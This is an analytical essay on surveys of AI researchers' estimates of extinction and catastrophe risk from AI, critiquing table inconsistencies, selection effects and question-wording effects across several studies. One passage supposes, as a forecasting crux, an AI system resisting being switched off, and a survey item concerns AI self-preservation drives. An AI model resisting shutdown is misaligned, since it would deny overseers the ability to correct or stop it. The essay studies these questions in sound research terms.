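Few people who started the 2023 survey avoided the question about AI's long-run impact, which they couldn't skip. 97% of them answered it and 95% finished the survey, compared with 76% and 73% in 2022. Less interested people may have been more likely to drop out in 2022, which could explain some of the fall in the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome between the two surveys.

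The team also argues that few respondents had a strong prior interest in the subject, since only 10.3% had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This shows that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample, but they could still have been overrepresented, and there is no matching figure for people who didn't respond that would let us check.

Two further comparisons would test more directly whether people's opinions affected who responded. The first is between people who answered the first invitation and those who answered only after the last reminder. Late respondents are often more like non-respondents, so if worry declined with each reminder, the real level of worry would probably be lower than the survey suggests. The second is between the paid and unpaid test groups, using only answers from before the team offered everyone the $50. The unpaid group should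 contain more people who took part out of interest, so if its members were more worried, that would suggest that worried people were more willing to take part. The paper reports neither comparison, and the test groups may be too small to show a modest difference, since each started with only about 1,000 addresses.

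## Do researchers who have thought more about AI's social impact expect worse outcomes?

Researchers who have thought more about AI's social impact seem to expect slightly worse outcomes. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Another published comparison shows a much larger difference, but it can't be right, because it contradicts a second table in the same paper and the survey's totals. Even the smaller difference doesn't show that thinking about AI makes people more worried, since worried people may think about it more.

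### The published results

Grace and colleagues compared the 1,113 respondents who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI's social impact with the 621 who said "very little" or "a little", leaving out the middle of the five-step scale.

| Result | Thought more | Thought less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 9% | 5% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10% | 71% | 34% |
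| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10% | 41% | 68% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 15% | 10% |

The first row comes from the extinction questions and the others from the long-run impact question. The shares come from one table in the paper, called the shares table below, and the last two medians come from another, called the medians table.

Some of the labels don't make clear what respondents had thought more about. The medians table calls its groups only "having thought more" and "having thought less". For the extinction medians, Grace and colleagues refer to people who had thought more "about the question", which could mean AI's social impacts or when HLMI will arrive, since the survey asked separately how much respondents had thought about each.

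### Why the two tables can't both be right

If a group's median answer is 5%, at most half the group can have answered above 10%. But the shares table lists 71% of the people who had thought more as giving "extremely bad" a probability above 10%.

The same reasoning applies to the other figures.

| Group and outcome | Median | Possible share above 10% | Published share above 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
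| Thought more, "extremely bad" | 5% | 50% or less | 71% |
| Thought less, "extremely bad" | 5% | 50% or less | 34% |
| Thought more, "extremely good" | 15% | 50% or more | 41% |
| Thought less, "extremely good" | 10% | 50% or less | 68% |

Only the 34% figure is possible. The two tables also conflict on which group was more hopeful. In the medians table, people who had thought more gave a higher chance to an extremely good outcome, but in the shares table they were much less likely to give it more than 10%.

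The figures would still conflict even if the medians table put people in the middle of the scale into one of the two groups. If they joined the people who had thought more, the group that had thought less would be the same 621 people in both tables, and 68% of them could not be above a median of 10%. If they joined the people who had thought less, the other group would be the same 1,113 people in both tables, and the 71% and 41% would still be impossible.

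The shares also clash with the survey's overall results, whatever the medians table contains. About 790 of the 1,113 people who had thought more (71%) and 211 of the 621 who had thought less (34%) gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, for a total of about 1,001. But in the whole sample, only about 1,022 of 2,704 people (37.8%) gave even 10% *or more*, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

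That leaves only about 21 people who could have answered 10% or more among the other 970, most of whom presumably said they had thought a moderate amount. So only about 2% of that moderate group would have answered 10% or more, compared with at least 34% of those who had thought little. The 21 would also have to include everyone in the other two groups who answered exactly 10%, which was a common answer.

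### What might have gone wrong

No single slip seems to explain the figures. The table below tests three possibilities against the medians.

| Possible slip in the shares table | "Extremely good" figures | "Extremely bad" figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two columns are the wrong way round | Both fit | 71% of those who had thought less is impossible |
| The figures are for people who gave 10% *or less* | Both fit | 66% of those who had thought less would be above 10%, which is impossible |
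| The cut-off was really "at least 5%" | 41% of those who had thought more is impossible | 71% fits, but 34% is too low |

A wrong cut-off would fit the overall total for "extremely bad". In the whole sample, 57.8%, or about 1,563 people, gave that outcome at least 5%. Subtracting the 1,001 in the two groups leaves 562 of the 970 people in between, or 58%, which lies between the two groups' 34% and 71%. If the cut-off was wrong, researchers who had thought more were much more worried after all. But the median for those who had thought less would then be below 5%, so the medians table would have to be wrong too.

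No correction or published reanalysis seems to have appeared. The same figures, and so the same contradiction, are in the January 2024 preprint and the peer-reviewed journal version of October 2025. The survey's web page, which AI Impacts last edited in July 2025, doesn't include these comparisons. The anonymized answers are on the Open Science Framework. If they include amount of thought, anyone could resolve the contradiction by counting how many people at each of the five levels of thought gave more than 10%.

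### What readers can rely on for now

The extinction medians are the most reliable of the three results because they don't conflict with anything else in the paper. The median among researchers who had thought more about AI's social impact was 9%. Hardly anyone answers 9%, so this probably means that either the two middle answers were 8% and 10%, or one of the few 9% answers was in the middle. In both cases, almost exactly half of this group gave 10% or higher.

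Answers across the whole sample also cluster on round numbers, so the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, puts the "real" median for the extinction questions at around 8% rather than 5% or 10%.

About 47% of all answers to the extinction questions gave a probability of 10% or higher. If half of the people who had thought more answered that way, and those in the middle of the scale fell somewhere between the other two groups, then between 37% and 45% of the people who had thought less must have done so, a gap of about 5 to 13 percentage points. If Grace and colleagues pooled all three extinction questions, the margin of error on this gap is about 5 points, so there is probably a real difference, though it could be small.

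Another reason to doubt the 71% is that respondents as a whole were more likely to give at least a 10% chance to extinction than to an "extremely bad" outcome. If the 71% is right, the people who had thought more were over 20 points more likely to give at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome than to extinction.

On the long-run impact question, the medians table is more reliable than the shares table because it is consistent with the whole-sample results. It shows almost no difference in overall optimism between researchers who have thought more about AI's social impact and those who have thought less.

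| Median probability | Thought more | Thought less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Both groups score about 0.4 on the scale from +2 to −2, using rescaled medians as before. People who had thought more gave a little less probability to the mildly good outcome and a little more to the extremely good and mildly bad ones. They seem to expect AI to make a bigger difference, good or bad. The two groups had the same median for "extremely bad", but the share of people who were very worried could still differ moderately between them.

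### How the paper uses the stronger claim

The faulty comparison matters because Grace and colleagues rely on it to defend the survey's estimates of risk. People are bad at judging small probabilities, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The paper cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. Perhaps AI researchers would also lower their 5% if they saw such examples.

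Grace and colleagues reply that researchers who had thought more about AI risks, and so had more practice reasoning about unlikely events, gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. In the preprint, they cite the shares table as evidence and conclude that more examples are unlikely to make respondents give "radically lower numbers".

The extinction medians give this reply some support, since people who had thought more about AI's impact didn't give lower answers. The medians for "extremely bad" are equal, so they give it none. Another weakness is that thinking about AI isn't necessarily practice with small probabilities. Someone can read about AI for years without comparing its dangers with the odds of a plane crash or an asteroid strike. Showing those odds to a random half of respondents before they answer would test the reply directly.

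### Learning or selection?

Grace and colleagues write that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may think about AI a lot because they are concerned, which would be a selection effect.

Either process could easily produce a gap as small as the one in the extinction answers. The table below shows two invented populations of 1,000 researchers. "Worried" means giving extinction at least a 10% chance.

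| | Thinking changes minds | Worried people think more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried at the start | 450 | 470 |
| Go on to think a lot about AI | 41% of everyone | 44% of the worried, 39% of the rest |
| Become worried as a result | 1 in 20 of those who think a lot | Nobody |
| Worried at the end, among those who thought a lot | 50% | 50% |
| Worried at the end, among everyone else | 45% | 45% |

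A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish between these populations. The real population could be a mixture of them, or something else could cause both the thinking and the worry. For example, people who work on large language models may hear more discussion of AI's dangers and also see faster progress. Selection could also hide an effect of learning. If people who find the arguments for AI risk unconvincing soon lose interest, most of those still thinking about it will be people who were persuaded.

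The survey might have attracted people with strong views on AI. Grace and colleagues note that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about AI's social impacts, and only 7.6% about when HLMI will arrive. They take these figures as evidence that few respondents had an ideological stake in the subject.

How reassuring this is depends on who counts as having thought a lot about social impacts. The 1,113 people who chose one of the top two answers are about 41% of those who answered the long-run impact question, four times as many as chose "a great deal". That is too large a share to call a fringe, though thinking a lot about a subject isn't the same as being ideological about it. The count of 1,113 comes from the faulty table, and if its column headings were the wrong way round, the share would be 23%.

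The survey's main result on risk, a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, doesn't depend on the respondents who had thought "a great deal" about AI's social impact. Even if all of them gave at least 5%, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median without the group would be the same. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also had a median of 5%, on both the extinction questions and the long-run impact question.

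### What do experts know about AI safety?

How much people say they have thought about something is a vague measure. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about specific ideas instead. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. The invitations also went to about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, where Field was doing the study.

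Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety on a five-step scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Idea | What it means | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
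| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(The abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

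Many respondents also didn't know some standard machine learning terms. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. So a researcher may not know a safety term simply because the field is large and its members specialize.

Researchers who knew AI safety ideas better tended to be more worried. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

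Field found that beliefs like these fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. The first group tended to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. They were also less familiar with safety research, and Field concludes that some skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

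The evidence for that is weak. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the real correlation could be anywhere from −0.04 to −0.40. The 15% figure is about four of 26 people.

Much of the correlation may also come from a few people who work in AI safety. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them in that part of the analysis. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence about two points higher than everyone else did, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15. Safety researchers are the clearest case of selection, since many presumably chose the job because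 they were worried. It would help to see the correlations without them.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that people can be concerned without knowing the literature. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. And 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

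### Do people change their minds when they hear the arguments?

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to detect learning. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short text and rated the statements again. The software randomly assigned each person one of four texts:

- an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why it is hard to give AI the right goals;
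- part of Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future;
- a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, with no mention of human-level AI or extinction, as a baseline.

The texts were assigned at random, so any difference between the groups' changes of opinion would come from the texts. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and strongly contrasting texts produced similar reactions. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

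The experiment was too small and too brief to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a point or more between two texts. That would be a big change of opinion after less than five minutes of reading. The result rules out very large changes from a short reading, but people who have thought "a great deal" about AI have done so for much longer.

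Longer exposure to the arguments did change some people's answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who also raised counterarguments, before taking questions.

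The main survey question repeated the 2023 question on extinction from any AI cause, with two changes. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they chose one of seven ranges instead of giving a number. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, reported as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

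The people who had heard least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates.

| Had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

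The same people answered twice in this study, so differences between people who are familiar with AI risk and people who aren't can't explain why individuals changed their answers. This makes the study better evidence that people changed their minds than any comparison in the 2023 survey.

It is weak evidence of *learning*, however. The audience heard mainly from someone who believes that AI threatens everyone's life, and a persuasive skeptic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. The study had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt they should give a higher answer after the talk, which Soares himself gave. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

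Before the talk, the audience's estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity with AI risk. That seems to conflict with the 2023 survey, but the difference could come from who chose to attend. People who know little about AI risk but go to an evening talk on a book with that title are probably more worried than most people who know little about it, so the usual link between familiarity and worry could disappear in such an audience. The audience also wasn't made up of AI researchers, since only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind.

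After the talk, newcomers gave higher estimates than people who already knew more (a correlation of −0.25). If learning steadily increased worry, the most familiar people should have been the most worried both before and after the talk. The pattern fits better with the first exposure having a large effect and later ones adding little. It would also appear if people who had already met the counterarguments were harder to persuade.

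### How to separate learning from selection

The most direct test of whether learning about AI risk changes researchers' estimates would be a randomized experiment. Several hundred AI researchers would give their estimates, and then a random half would spend a few hours reading about and discussing AI risk. The other half would get the same material after everyone had answered again. Any extra change in the first half's estimates would be an effect of the material. A third survey some months later would show whether the change lasted.

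The material would have to include the best arguments on both sides, perhaps through a structured debate between experts. Otherwise the study would measure how persuasive one side is. Groups could also hear the two sides in different orders, in case people adopt the view they heard first or last.

The study would have to be much larger than Field's. If learning explains the whole gap in the extinction answers, and the material has as much effect as years of private thought, the study would need about 220 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap, and about 1,560 in each half for a 5-point gap. Comparing each person's answer with their earlier one would reduce these numbers considerably, because people who start out worried mostly stay worried.

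Some people, probably the least interested, would skip the reading, so comparing only those who finished it would reintroduce selection bias. The analysis should instead compare everyone who was offered the material with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they read it.

A cheaper method would be to survey the same people twice, a year or two apart, without trying to teach them anything. If worry leads people to think more about AI's impact, those who first gave high estimates of the risk should report a larger increase in thinking by the second survey. If thinking changes minds, those who started thinking more between the surveys should change their estimates more than others who began with the same views. This would be less conclusive than random assignment, because an event such as a new job could change both how much people think about AI's impact and what they expect. But AI Impacts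 already asks both questions, so it would mainly need respondents' permission to link their answers across surveys.

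## How much of the disagreement do these groups account for?

The groups account for very little of the disagreement in the 2023 survey. Two researchers from the same region or kind of employer usually differed far more than the group averages did. Region and prior thought about AI's impact probably each account for only 1% or 2% of the variation in estimates of extinction risk, and region for about 3% of the variation in predicted dates for HLMI. The wording of the questions affected those dates more than any background factor did. Studies of why experts disagree point instead to their beliefs, such as how fast they think AI will progress and whether they think society will react in time.

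### The spread inside the groups

Answers to the question on extinction from any AI cause had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and the middle half of them spanned 19 points. The medians of the groups differed by less. They were 5 points apart for researchers educated in Asia and in North America, 4 points apart for people who had thought more and less about AI's social impact, and the same for industry and academia.

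The share of variance explained puts both kinds of difference on one scale. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If everyone gave exactly their own group's average answer, the only variance left would be the variance between groups. Dividing that by the real variance gives the share that the grouping explains. It is 0% when the groups have the same mean, and 100% when everyone in a group gives the same answer and the groups differ. For two groups, the formula is

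share explained = p(1 − p) × d² / s²

where *p* is the proportion of people in one group, *d* is the gap between the group means and *s* is the standard deviation of all the answers. With two equal groups, a gap of 5 points and a standard deviation of 23, the share is 0.25 × 25 / 529, or about 1%.

The next table shows how large a gap between groups would have to be to account for more of the disagreement. Its last column gives the typical error from guessing that each person's answer is their group's mean. The error would be 23 points for someone who didn't know the group.

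| Gap between the means of two equal groups | Share of variance explained | Typical error when guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1% | 22.9 points |
| 10 points | 5% | 22.4 points |
| 20 points | 19% | 20.7 points |
| 30 points | 43% | 17.4 points |

These figures show only the order of magnitude, because the published gaps are between medians and the formula needs means.

Counting only whether each person gave extinction at least a 10% chance avoids relying on means. The smallest regional gap that fits the published medians is 5 points, with 50% of the Asian group and 45% of everyone else giving at least that chance. This gap would explain about 0.2% of the variance in the yes-or-no answer, and even a 15-point gap would explain about 2%. The gap by amount of prior thought is likely 5 to 13 points, which would explain between 0.2% and 1.6%.

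A gap between groups can be real and important even if it explains only a small share of the variance. With thousands of respondents, a survey can detect a difference that explains 1% of the variance, and such a difference can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the small share does mean that nearly all the disagreement about extinction would remain if every region gave the same average answer.

### Wording as a yardstick

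The 11-year regional gap in HLMI forecasts sounds large, but changes in the question produced larger ones. All the years below count from 2023.

| What differed | Earlier 50% date | Later 50% date | Later date as a multiple of the earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region of first degree (estimated) | 18 years (Asia) | 29 years (everyone else) | 1.6 |
| Framing of the HLMI question | 17 years (fixed probabilities) | 34 years (fixed years) | 2.0 |
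| Tasks or occupations | 24 years (HLMI, 2047) | 93 years (FAOL, 2116) | 3.9 |
| Year of the survey | 24 years (2023) | 37 years (2022) | 1.5 |

Region mattered about as much as the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is the hardest to interpret because some respondents may think the two events will happen at different times. If they are the same event, as Grace and colleagues suggest they nearly are, the wording and order of the questions changed the forecast by almost 70 years.

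Among individual respondents, region would explain about 3% of the variance in HLMI dates in 2023, and framing about 6%. The largest regional gap in any wave was in 2016, between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America, and it would explain only about 12% of the variance among those two groups. These figures are rough, because they treat differences between dates as ratios and use the spread of individual dates implied by the 2016 regression. The 2023 figures also assume that typical individuals differed as much as the averaged curves did.

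Question wording and region had similar effects on answers about extinction. Differences between the three extinction questions explain about 0.6% of the variance in the answers.

### What it means that wording matters more

The framing can't explain the regional gap, because it was assigned at random, but its effect is large enough that attaching a calendar year to a group is risky. Suppose the framing doubled the number of years in everyone's forecast and region had the same proportional effect under both framings. The 50% dates would then be roughly as follows.

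| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Educated in Asia | 13 years | 26 years |
| Educated elsewhere | 20 years | 41 years |

On these estimates, researchers educated in Asia who saw the fixed-years framing would seem to expect HLMI later than researchers educated elsewhere who saw the other framing. Comparing groups is fair only if both answered the same mix of questions, which is usually the case within one survey but often not between two.

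The framing effect also suggests that many respondents don't have a date in mind before someone asks for one. The fixed-probabilities framing asks for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely, which may encourage people to assume that it will arrive. Someone asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years can stay doubtful without naming a date. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

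Grace and colleagues argue that if seemingly unimportant changes in how a question is framed lead to large changes in the answers, even the average answer may not be a good guide to the truth. They also point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be quite accurate. Averaging works for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not for a framing that pushes most people in the same direction. Averaging two framings helps only if the truth lies between them.

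### Forecasters with different track records

If background accounts for so little, something else must explain why some people think extinction from AI is nearly impossible and others think it quite likely. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied this disagreement in several ways.

The institute first held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part, 80 "superforecasters" and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The participants made forecasts and argued about them in four stages, with incentives to be both accurate and persuasive. Grace and colleagues report the participants' median estimates of the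 chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The first and last medians are 4.4 points apart, about the same as the regional gap in the 2023 survey. But the higher is about 12 times the lower, whereas the regional medians differed by a factor of two. For small probabilities, the ratio often matters more than the difference. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster should care a lot whether its chance is 0.4% or 5%. Variance in percentage points barely reflects that gap, because it depends mostly on a few answers of 50% or more.

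The figures for experts are uncertain. Only 15 people were general experts on existential risk, and many of them presumably chose that work because the risk worried them. The tournament's question covered only literal extinction by 2100, so its estimates should also be lower than those from the 2023 survey.

Track records don't show which group is right. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

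### A debate between worried and skeptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and published their forecasts in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

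The strict definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that left the world, for at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A world that machines control but in which billions of people live comfortably would not count. The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Both groups' estimates were higher under this definition, but they were still 31 points apart.

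The participants worked together to find "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their minds the most. For example, if seeing an AI system resist being switched off would raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 5%, then whether that happens by 2030 would be a crux for that skeptic. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, and the participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

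The skeptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. Both were asked how likely AI was to have severe negative effects within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The median answer was 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what will happen this century rather than about whether advanced AI could ever be a serious danger.

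The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap does not represent AI researchers in general. The study shows what people still disagree about after long discussion. Participants' views changed little, which fits Field's suggestion that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's largest study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. The panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists.

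Experts gave a range as well as a best guess for most of their forecasts, so Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 20% of work hours and another expects 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each best guess is 10 points from their average of 30%, so disagreement and uncertainty contribute equally to the total variance. The split in the panel's answers was similar, with 51% of the variation coming from disagreement and 49% from uncertainty.

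An expert's profession explained little of the disagreement. Differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, but individuals differed widely. A quarter of experts gave a chance above 81% that AI would by 2040 solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, and another quarter gave a chance below 30%.

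The panel also shows that much of the disagreement is stable. Experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then did so again about nine months later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. If answers were mostly guesses made on the spot, more people should have changed their forecasts by a large amount. But one level is a big step on this scale, so the answers could still be quite noisy.

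Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In spring 2026, the institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that can outdo a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This three-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty of the median expert, who gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance to a date after 2065.

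Wording was a problem for this panel too. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panelists had estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario matched events best, not the probability of the scenario itself. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its description. A commenter on the same post also argued that the slowest scenario on offer already described faster progress than many forecasters expected, which could have pushed answers upwards.

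### Does the expected pace of progress explain the disagreement?

The best candidate for a belief that separates people is how fast they expect AI to improve. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Each person answered for a slow case, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid case, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert answers.

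| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By 2100 the difference is a factor of five. Two researchers could both accept the figures in the last row, and so agree about how dangerous slow and rapid progress would each be, but disagree about which is more likely. If one gave slow progress a 90% chance and rapid progress 10%, and the other gave the reverse, their overall estimates would be about 3% and 9%. Those are further apart than the medians of any two groups in the 2023 survey.

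This still explains only part of the disagreement, because the panelists also differed when they considered the same scenario. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become as large as the definition required, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. They also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any future disaster, while others saw pandemics or wars as separate dangers.

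The 2023 results by region fit the idea that pace matters, since the Asian group expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction. But the two groups compared could differ in many other ways. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between how soon individuals expected HLMI and how good they thought it would be. Grace and colleagues could test the idea directly by checking whether individuals who gave earlier HLMI dates in 2023 also gave higher extinction estimates, but they have not published that result.

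### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

An open-ended question gives a very different impression of what researchers think. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had posted papers on AI to a preprint archive since 2020. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyze 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* One of the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into topics, with up to three topics for each answer.

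| Topic | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the public debate exaggerates how much researchers prioritize extreme risks. They also criticize the 2023 survey for treating respondents as experts with privileged knowledge of the future, and for asking them to estimate the probability of extinction in a way that left no room for other concerns.

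The 3.4% is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%, because one question is about priority and the other about probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks AI is already spreading misinformation might well name misinformation as the biggest worry. Answers to the 2023 survey followed the same pattern when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

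The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The last three topics in the table add up to 8.4%, or a little less if some answers fell under more than one. Some answers about malicious use may have been about weapons that could kill billions, and the 2023 question on extinction from any AI cause would include such weapons.

The two results are still in some tension. If researchers took a 5% chance of human extinction literally, one might expect more of them to name it first, since nothing else on the list is nearly as bad. Perhaps many see a distant danger as someone else's problem, or perhaps they wrote 5% because they were asked for a number and 5% seemed suitably small. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so we don't know whether those who give high probabilities are also the ones who name extinction as their main worry.

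O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers' main worries differed more by their belief about AGI than by their employer. About 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest. Hype was the main worry of 2% of those who agreed and 10% of the rest. By employer, 7% of people in firms named hype, compared with 4% in universities and research organizations. On the measure used earlier, belief that AGI is inevitable explains about 3% of the variance in who named hype, and employer about 0.3%. Both shares are small, partly because few people in any group named hype.

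The widest gap was between researchers and the public. While 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, only 57% of the UK public did in an official survey in 2023. The three harms that both groups chose most often were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, so they differed mainly about the benefits. The researchers were from around the world, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences in the answers of those based in the UK.

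### How much do researchers think they disagree?

Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the 2023 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

Only one in ten respondents thought they disagreed a lot with the typical researcher, but their forecasts were further apart than that suggests. If individual dates in 2023 varied as much as the 2016 regression implies, about half of respondents gave a date less than two fifths or more than two and a half times as far away as the typical one. With a typical date 20 years away, that means less than 8 or more than 50 years away.

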